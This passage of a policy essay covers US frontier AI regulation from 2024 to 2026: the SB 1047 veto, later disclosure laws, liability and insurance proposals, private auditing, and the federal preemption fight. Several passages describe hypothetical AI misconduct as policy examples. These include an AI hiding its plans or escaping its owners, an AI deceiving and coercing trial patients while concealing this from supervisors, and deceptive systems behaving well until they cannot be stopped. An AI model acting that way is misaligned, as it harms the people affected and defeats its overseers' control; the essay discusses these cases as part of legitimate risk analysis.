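Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted more of the bill's premises than of its libertarian opponents'. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and thought that rules for California alone might be justified if Congress did nothing.

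He had two main objections. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". The start-ups had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill reached too far. His second objection, which resembles Ng's, was that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

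Newsom was right that the bill would have missed cheap but dangerous models. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but not the $100 million minimum. That gap would have been a reason to widen the bill or to pass it as a first step. His claim that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" is less accurate, because the tests and safeguards concerned only critical harms. A developer would have had no extra duties if someone used its model to summarise emails.

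Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his only ones. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, noted the "staunch resistance" of many in Silicon Valley, and Google and Meta had joined OpenAI in opposing the bill. Newsom boasted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and the letter from Congress made a veto easier for a Democrat. But Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, and Anthropic was mildly favourable. Newsom had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, so he was not opposed to all regulation of the industry.

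The best evidence that something besides his stated objections influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is that he signed SB 53 a year later. Both objections apply to SB 53 too, since it also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how people use them. He could answer that a rough threshold does less damage in a law that mainly collects information, and he may well have thought so. SB 53 also cost the companies far less, and they fought it less hard.

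The academics seem to have influenced Newsom more than the libertarian think tanks did, since his language was closer to the academics' and he appointed Li to help lead a group of experts on what to do next. The two camps had some ties, as Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up. After the veto, Ball wrote an essay that the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits, summarised as a warning that attempts to over-regulate AI would probably continue.

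### Three disclosure laws

The expert group published its California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the report's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government the means to check their claims. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

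Companies got further concessions before the bill passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

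New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026. Its House of Representatives had voted for the bill unanimously, according to *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026). All three laws use the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

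| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Required shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
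| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses the same casualty figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models everywhere. This partly answers the fear of fifty conflicting state regimes, which opponents have cited in campaigning for a federal law to override state laws.

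The fines in the newer laws are too small to deter a large developer alone. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $200 million for a model whose training compute cost $2 billion, which is 200 times the maximum in SB 53. The newer laws rely more on publicity and on the trouble a company would have in court if it ignored its own published plan.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in this approach. According to Pho, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The late amendment on actual harm may be one reason. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 covered autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. But the model would also have had to exceed both of the bill's thresholds.

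OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53. Newsom has moved in the same direction. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, he told state agencies on 18 September 2026 to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors stationed inside companies, wider incident reporting and kill switches. SB 1047, which he had vetoed, included outside audits and a shutdown capability. His office announced the next steps two months after that instruction in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

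### Why Ball supported SB 53

SB 1047 had divided people into camps. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Wiener compared the feud to the one between the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. The law professor Kevin Frazier said on a Lawfare podcast that the bill became "a litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community. Under that test Ball counted as an opponent of safety, so his support for SB 53 looked like a change of sides. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Ball called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices".

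Ball's position had changed less than this suggests. In October 2024, weeks after the veto, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in *Time* that frontier developers should disclose more about their models' abilities and risks and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 requires much of this. It does not require a company to guarantee how others will use its model, and no agency sets the content of the company's safety plan. Ball could therefore support it without contradicting what he had written about the impossibility of guarantees.

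Disclosure also suits someone who thinks the evidence for catastrophe is weak but might improve. The reports will help show whether the danger is real or exaggerated, and if it is real, legislators will have better evidence than speculation to act on. Ball also proposed giving companies some protection from lawsuits if they agreed to checks by private auditors. He served on the advisory group for the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 study of how to implement SB 53, and has since joined OpenAI.

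Others in these circles opposed both bills. In September 2025 two senior officials at Andreessen Horowitz argued that AI bills in California and New York risked breaching the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. Thierer wanted Congress to set the rules and objected to California setting them for the whole country, even when the rules were light. The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* reported that companies and investors also warned of damage to American competitiveness. SB 53 seems unlikely to do such damage, since most of the companies it covers already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

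### The threshold two years later

Ball, in his complaint about cheap models, and Newsom, in his about small ones, both predicted that training compute would become a poor guide to danger. Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations is strong evidence that they were right. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, added that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, so companies are not just moving the computation to a later, uncounted stage. Many of the models used "considerably less" than the threshold. A commenter on the same page pointed out that the largest models could still exceed it, since Kaplan said only "most."

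These laws can therefore miss models near the frontier. Under SB 53, a company with high revenue remains covered if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, but it must publish reports only for models above that threshold. Anthropic publishes reports for models below it anyway, but the law would not require a less scrupulous company to report on a very capable model that it had trained efficiently enough to stay under the threshold.

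The $100 million minimum in SB 1047 would have made this worse. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, training with 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $83 million. A model could therefore exceed the compute threshold and still fall outside the bill. As chips got cheaper, more models would have been exempt for this reason.

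This supports a different trigger rather than no law at all. Wiener's first draft had such a trigger in the benchmark clause that Ball criticised, which would have covered any model that performed like a 10^26-operation model from 2024, however little computing it took. Wiener gave that up to protect start-ups, since a rule that still covers dangerous abilities as they become cheaper to build will eventually reach small companies. A compute threshold is also more practical because a developer can calculate compute before training but can only guess at benchmark scores.

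In June 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, for instance by covering any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research. This would cover everything Anthropic or OpenAI builds, whatever the model's size. It would also cover a rich laboratory with no revenue, which the $500 million revenue test in the state laws misses. It would not cover a small company that used distillation to copy most of a frontier model's abilities.

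## 2023–2026: liability, insurance and private auditors in place of licences

SB 1047 and the laws that followed it specified precautions for developers to take or disclose. Some people who took the danger seriously but distrusted regulators instead wanted developers to pay for the risks they imposed on others. Developers would then have their own reasons to reduce those risks, and officials would not need to know in advance how to do it.

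### Charging for a risk of death

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that a strict libertarian could object to AI development without making an exception to their principles. Libertarians commonly hold that a factory owner who fills the neighbours' air with lead dust should pay for the damage. Soares thought the same reasoning applied to a risk of death, because a company takes something from strangers without paying if it keeps the profits when its gamble succeeds and leaves them with the losses when it fails.

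Ordinary liability insurance cannot make an AI developer pay for the risk of ending the world. An insurer knows that nobody would be left to make a claim, so it would sell the cover for almost nothing. Soares's "apocalypse insurance" would therefore pay out in advance to everyone the developer endangers, as the price of being allowed to endanger them.

The price depends heavily on the size of the risk. American regulators usually value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million, a hypothetical 0.1 percent chance of death is worth $10,000 per person, so a developer would owe 340 million Americans $3.4 trillion before paying anyone abroad, which would amount to a ban. If the chance were one in a million, the developer would owe each American $10, or $3.4 billion altogether, which a large company could afford.

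Consent is another difficulty because some people would refuse any price, and a strict reading of property rights would let any one of them stop the whole project. Otherwise somebody must set a price for everyone, and whoever did so would look much like a regulator. Soares admitted that the world had no means of running such a scheme, and he campaigned for governments to enforce a global shutdown as a last resort. He makes a good case that libertarian principles allow controls on AI, but he does not offer a working substitute for such controls.

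### What an ordinary lawsuit misses

American courts can already make a careless developer pay for injuries, but only up to what the developer is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm worth $100 billion wants to release a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $0.1 billion. If $1 billion of extra testing would remove the danger, it would prevent ten times its cost in expected harm, but the firm would save money by skipping it.

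The table compares several ways of changing the firm's calculation. It assumes that insurers charge premiums equal to the expected loss and can tell whether the firm has done the testing, and that the testing would prevent near misses as well as the catastrophe.

| Rule | What the firm expects to pay without the testing | Would it spend $1 billion on the testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $0.1 billion | No |
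| Compulsory insurance for $1 trillion of harm | About $1 billion in premiums | It would roughly break even |
| Compulsory insurance for all $10 trillion | About $10 billion in premiums | Yes, if anyone could sell the policy |
| Punitive damages of $50 billion after a near miss, which has a 20 percent chance of happening | $10 billion | Yes |

No insurer could sell the policy in the third row, because the world's reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024. Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter, avoid this problem because the firm pays while it still has the money.

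### Paying for near misses

Hanson doubted a fast takeoff would happen, but he did not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate, including his own, so he looked for a rule that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and little harm if it was low. In *Foom Liability*, he reasoned that a takeover requires so many things to go wrong together that near misses should be much more common than takeovers. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the ability to do much damage.

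A developer would be liable for such an accident however careful it had been, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already are. It would have to carry insurance and would owe

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount that keeps the amount owed above zero even if there is little harm, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of Hanson's eight warning signs that contributed to the harm. The signs are self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owners, greatly changed values, fighting the owners for control, and stealing other people's property.

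The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is the sort of case Hanson had in mind. If it did $5 million of harm, and the law set M at $5 million and F at 3, OpenAI would owe $810 million if a court found four of the warning signs, such as agency, a wide range of tasks, deception and poor monitoring. A fifth would raise this to $2.4 billion, so lawyers would argue at length over phrases like "intentional deception". An advantage of the rule is that no jury needs to estimate the chance of human extinction. But it would do little about misuse, since a terrorist who used an obedient chatbot to make a virus would set off few of the warning signs.

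Yudkowsky, Hanson's old opponent, said he could see the rule "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply on LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, initially treated the proposal as close to a total ban on human-level AI, but concluded that it was better than a pause and called for the most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

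Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a liability scheme that also covers misuse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so courts should award damages for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI that cannot honestly recruit enough patients for a drug trial, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive another $20 million.

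American law makes this difficult. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. Weil wants legislatures to change the rules in advance, because the penalty can affect what developers do only if they expect it.

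The jury would also have to estimate a risk that nobody can measure. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and earlier, whereas a jury knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers licensing, but it does little to address the worry that jurors who have just heard from injured patients will guess too high.

Punitive damages also require a near miss to punish. In the table, the near miss had a 20 percent chance. If the chance were only 2 percent, the court would have to award $500 billion for the firm to expect to pay $10 billion, and the firm has only $100 billion. For punitive damages to cover the full expected cost of the catastrophe, a near miss must be at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, because the catastrophe would cost 100 times what the firm is worth. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if warnings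 are rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect that they will be. People who fear a deceptive AI have a reason to expect few warnings, since such a system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped.

A firm might also learn to prevent embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledged this problem in the LessWrong discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wanted damages to depend heavily on how closely an accident was connected to the larger danger, so that firms would save the most money by fixing faults that could also cause a disaster.

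Weil's other tool is compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. It costs the developer money from the day of release, before anything has gone wrong, and gives a cautious outsider a say. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance, because a developer would need either a policy or enough capital to do without one before it could release its model. Insurers would in effect issue the licences. This may appeal to libertarians because an insurer loses money if it is too lax and customers if it is too strict, while a government agency mostly gets blamed for being too lax. But insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and they have none for this kind of disaster.

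Neither insurance nor punitive damages can compensate anyone after extinction. Premiums would reflect only disasters with surviving claimants, and punitive damages go to the victims of an earlier, smaller accident. Both can prevent extinction only by making developers more careful about survivable accidents. They also affect only developers whom a court can hold liable. Weil concedes that his scheme weakens if governments take over AI projects or developers move abroad. He also concedes that no court would hold Meta responsible if one of its open models helped Chinese laboratories catch up and this led OpenAI to be careless.

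### Ball's case against lawsuits

Dean Ball thought lawsuits were the wrong tool for dealing with harm that customers do with a developer's model. He was then at Mercatus and a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) pointed out that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, because people use telephones for all kinds of things. He also imagined a world of apes where somebody finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. He argued that if the seller were liable for everything the drinkers later did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water for long.

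He also had practical complaints. Roughly half of the money in American injury suits goes to lawyers and other costs instead of the victims, and lawyers prefer to sue whoever is richest. A Chinese start-up built the agent Manus on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, which made Anthropic the obvious company to sue if a user did harm with it, whether or not Anthropic was most at fault. One bad ruling by a judge who knew nothing about AI could also set the whole industry back by months.

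The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model may well write the fraudster's script, which a telephone company does not do, and the model's developer can often detect and refuse the request. Ball also limits his own objection, since he thinks a company should face a lawsuit if its model escapes during the company's own tests and starts defrauding people. His plan would therefore leave Weil's remedy available for most cases of lost control.

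### Private governance, step by step

Ball wanted to replace lawsuits over customers' misuse with inspections by private bodies, under a law that works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. Developers choose whether to join one, and it audits its members every year.
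3. A developer that passes gets a certificate, which protects it from injury and property suits over what its customers do with its models.
4. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission regularly reviews the private bodies. If it finds that one has been negligent, it can revoke that body's licence, and all of the body's clients lose their protection.

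The idea came partly from *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Ball wanted several private bodies to compete, so that they would try different methods and would lose members if they imposed too many requirements. The commission would have no broad power to write rules. A developer that disliked every private body could stay outside the system and risk lawsuits under existing law, so the system would have to compete with that law.

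The public would give up little deterrence against catastrophes in this exchange, because the firm worth $100 billion in the earlier example expected to pay only $0.1 billion for a $10 trillion disaster. Audits might well do more to prevent one. But the threat of a lawsuit does deter an ordinary fraud that costs victims $50 million, and the victims would lose that deterrent. Ball suggested that legislators could limit developers' protection from lawsuits to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million. On these numbers, that limit would be backwards, because it would remove liability where it deters harm and keep it where the developer could not pay.

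### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball also wanted the rules to cover companies instead of models, through the spending test that he and Ramakrishnan proposed. Their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), gives o1-mini as an example of what a compute threshold can miss. This small OpenAI model almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, but it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming by working through problems before answering.

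They also ask what counts as training. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a run that failed halfway, or let a finished model keep learning from its users. If one state counted this computing and another didn't, the same model might need a safety plan in only one of them. The spending test avoids most of these questions. It also covers things no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how the company guards its secrets, whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems, and what it does with models it has not released.

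The test spares start-ups, but it is more intrusive in another way, since the government would supervise a company's internal decisions as well as its products. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, a comparison unlikely to reassure many libertarians.

### What happened to SB 813

California considered a version of Ball's plan almost immediately. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The original bill protected companies much more broadly than Ball had proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity", because a certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. For example, a taxi company that noticed its certified self-driving software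 was dangerous but used it anyway could have owed nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of its cars.

The committee also warned that private bodies competing for clients would lower their standards. Applicants would have audited their own independence, and Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the bodies. Consumer lawyers and child-safety advocates opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress, whose objections included vague terms and the exclusion of industry. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was more receptive to the bill, but warned legislators against deciding too early who should certify companies.

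McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could try to rebut. The bill still stalled that year. Fathom then planned a new version with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios.

Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026 without the liability protection that Ball was relying on to bring developers in. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A state agency has until 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". California will have a list of approved auditors, but no developer has to hire one. The Senate approved the final amendments by 37 votes to none, which suggests that little in the bill was still contested. Illinois, which requires audits from 2028, may give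 those auditors more business than California does.

### Who checks the auditors?

The developers would pay the auditors, and an auditor who is too severe may lose the client. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. SB 813 forbids any payment that depends on the result of an audit, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Ball's 2025 paper dealt mainly with the auditors' staff. It suggested making them sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many could come from the industry.

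*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further. Its contributors included Ball, Weil, Ramakrishnan and Lauren Wagner of the Abundance Institute. It recommends standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one such way, in which a central body would fund the assessors. Central funding would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract more than any rule about shareholdings.

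Ball relied on the commission's power to revoke a private body's licence as the safeguard against lax standards. If a careless developer causes a disaster and the body that certified it loses its licence, the body's other clients lose their protection from lawsuits too, so careful developers have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. But the threat becomes less believable as a body grows. If one body certified all of the leading laboratories, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might well be unwilling to do that. The penalty also comes after the harm, so it works for a bad accident but not for a catastrophe that ends the system.

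In *What Should Be Done*, published in June 2026, Ball suggested that separate bodies could cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that improves itself. If each body had its own subject, developers would have less opportunity to shop around, but this would also remove some of the competition that was meant to keep the rules light.

The 2026 version of the plan is more open to the charge that auditors would only check whether a company follows its own rules. In the 2025 version, private bodies would write the standards. In 2026 Ball proposed that auditors start by checking whether developers keep to the safety frameworks that state laws already require them to publish, which means a company could pass more easily by promising less. Ball called the criticism legitimate, but replied that nobody yet knows how to write a really good safety standard, that the laboratories are best placed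 to try, and that there is little time. After a few years inside the companies, auditors might agree on best practices, which they or a government agency could turn into common standards.

That is a reasonable way to begin, as long as auditors may report that a framework is inadequate even when the company follows it. Brundage and colleagues want them to judge companies against industry best practice as well. But the same paper describes four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet technically possible. Test results can also mislead because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out, it is still hard to build a test that reliably measures what its designers intend.

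Ball preferred private auditors to government inspectors partly because they could offer much higher salaries, buy computing power quickly and invent new methods, such as using AI to monitor a company continuously. He also thought foreign governments would trust private auditors more than an American government agency. He wrote that governments might reward certified companies with legal protection or public contracts, or might require the largest laboratories to hold a certificate. A compulsory certificate would be a licence from a private body, but companies could choose among several bodies working to published standards, which would make it harder for one official to punish a company he disliked.

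Ball wrote that by June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had "all gestured in support" of the broad idea, though under different names and probably not in every detail. He was about to join OpenAI, but had been making the proposal for about 18 months. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in September, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill for independent verification. The Great American AI Act, another federal proposal, would require audits of large developers, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December.

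The three laboratories are meanwhile designing their own body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. That organisation answers to a federal agency, but the laboratories plan to launch theirs without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This would leave out the commission that Ball was counting on to supervise the private bodies.

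## 2025–2026: the campaign to block state AI laws

Opponents of state AI bills had been fighting them one legislature at a time. In 2025 the think tanks and investors tried to get Congress to bar every state from enforcing its AI laws. Their first attempt would have covered SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the audits that Illinois later required.

### From a "learning period" to a ten-year ban

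Thierer was already calling for preemption in January 2024, before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. He argued that many small state and local rules would together do serious damage, and that Congress should protect AI as it had protected the internet in the 1990s. He was not hopeful, because no AI bill then before Congress would have overridden much state regulation, and he feared that any bill that passed would add federal mandates on top of the state ones.

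Later that year he proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules while they found out which ones they needed. This was easier to legislate than a national framework, because members of Congress who could not agree on federal AI rules might still agree to stop states from writing their own.

The phrase was familiar from commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress stopped the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of passengers on private spacecraft until the industry had more experience, and it has extended that period several times. But the agency still licenses commercial launches to protect people on the ground, who never agreed to take the risk. An AI catastrophe would also mostly harm people who hadn't agreed to the risk, so the precedent is a better argument for delaying rules on risks to a model's users than for delaying rules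 on risks to everyone else.

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The exceptions included laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like other technology, and criminal penalties. States could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot but could not have required developers to publish safety plans. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, the day after Thierer testified to one of its subcommittees.

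Thierer had proposed the idea before Congress took it up, so he is a plausible source. But OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws that March, and large companies would probably have pressed for something similar without him.

*Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (RealClearPolicy, 2025), which supported the campaign, argued that start-ups could not keep track of more than 1,000 pending state bills and that the confusion would drive companies abroad and help China. Most state bills never become law, so that number exaggerates what a start-up would have had to obey. The complaint also fits Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which applied to many businesses that merely used AI to help decide whom to hire or lend to, much better than it fits the laws about catastrophe, which put their main duties on a handful of very large developers.

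The moratorium would have suspended both kinds of law, including the disclosure laws meant to supply evidence, so it was a poor way to learn. Ten years was also a long time to wait when forecasters disagreed about whether AI would transform the world in three years or thirty.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But everything in a budget bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test.

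Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. He and other senators had complained about the growing patchwork of state rules at a hearing in May, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*. Under his June draft, a state that wanted its share of a $42 billion broadband construction programme had to stop enforcing its AI laws. He later tied the condition to $500 million of new money instead, but Democrats argued that the wording still put the rest of a state's broadband funds at risk. Rural states, many of them Republican, stood to lose the most money.

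Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz on 29 June. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents pointed out that almost any law burdens somebody, so companies could still have challenged the exempted laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed removing the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

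The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the deal had collapsed. A vote two days earlier would have been far closer. But Republican opposition was still decisive, since the provision failed even though its supporters controlled both chambers and the White House and used a procedure that needed no Democratic votes.

### Why some conservatives broke away

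Blackburn's state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. She said Congress should not block such laws until it had passed federal ones on privacy and children's safety. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, organised a letter from 17 Republican governors who objected to losing their states' powers. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, campaigned against the ban as a gift to large technology companies. Josh Hawley, who had wanted AI developers to be licensed in 2023, also opposed it.

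Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the House bill and then said she had not known it contained the moratorium. She argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so it was dangerous to stop the states from regulating it for that long. Thierer and his colleagues had used the same uncertainty to argue against regulating AI. Greene's argument is at least as sound as theirs, since a legislature that does not know what is coming has reason to keep its options open.

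Few of the rebels relied on the catastrophe argument, and it was not prominent among state officials either. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a letter from Gonzalez, Hester and other state legislators that Gary Marcus also signed, began its list of dangers with deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. Groups worried about extinction did campaign against the moratorium, but they won because parents, musicians and governors wanted the same result for other reasons. Andreessen had warned about this kind of coalition, though most of its members were what he would have called Baptists, meaning sincere believers in regulation.

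### The White House route

The investors had done better inside the executive branch. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, which ended the requirement that companies report large training runs. Three days later he ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was one of the officials in charge. Sacks thought fear of AI had become an excuse for regulation, and he became the administration's main advocate of overriding state AI laws.

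Ball joined the White House science office in April 2025 and was the main staff author of the plan, which the administration published in July, three weeks after the Senate vote. The plan was gentler on state laws than the moratorium. Agencies awarding discretionary AI funds were to consider a state's regulations and avoid funding states whose rules would waste the money, but the plan also endorsed states' right to pass "prudent laws". It also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA. Ball later wrote in *What Should Be Done* that he had put his warnings about AI risk into the plan. It is good evidence that the administration was not uniformly dismissive of AI risk in the summer of 2025.

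By autumn the side that dismissed the catastrophe argument was winning, though Republican leaders again failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. A draft executive order that leaked in November criticised California's SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, even though the law was meant to gather evidence about that risk.

The revised order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 left out that phrase. It required the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money. The order also asked two federal agencies to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules. Sacks and the White House science adviser were to draft a bill for Congress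 that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

The order could not override a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can do that, and a lawsuit needs an existing legal ground. The threat of losing money may have discouraged some legislators, but it did not stop New York or Illinois from enacting their disclosure laws.

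In June 2026, after the administration had begun restricting model releases, Ball looked back at the leaked draft. He wrote that some officials and outside allies had spent a year "singing a lullaby" about the risks and had treated modest state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws were meant to prevent. He called this a mistake and said he regretted not countering their advice more forcefully while he was in the White House.

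Ball was apologizing for losing an argument, not for having held the wrong view. He said he had been making his case "for nearly two years", which means since the second half of 2024. That fits the article he wrote with Kokotajlo that October, but not his email of April 2024, in which he dismissed SB 1047's scenarios as science fiction. His opinion seems to have changed between the two. He also did not blame the administration as a whole, because most of the people making its decisions by June 2026 had not worked on AI policy a year earlier.

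### Should libertarians want one national rule?

Preemption divided libertarians because they want fewer rules for new technology but also want to keep power away from Washington.

Thierer argued in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee in 2025 that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in protecting interstate commerce. A model developed in California is available in every state on the day of its release, so a strict law in one large state can in practice bind people who never voted for it. Thierer also quoted the warning that "paperwork favors the powerful", though the California and New York laws impose most of their paperwork only on large developers.

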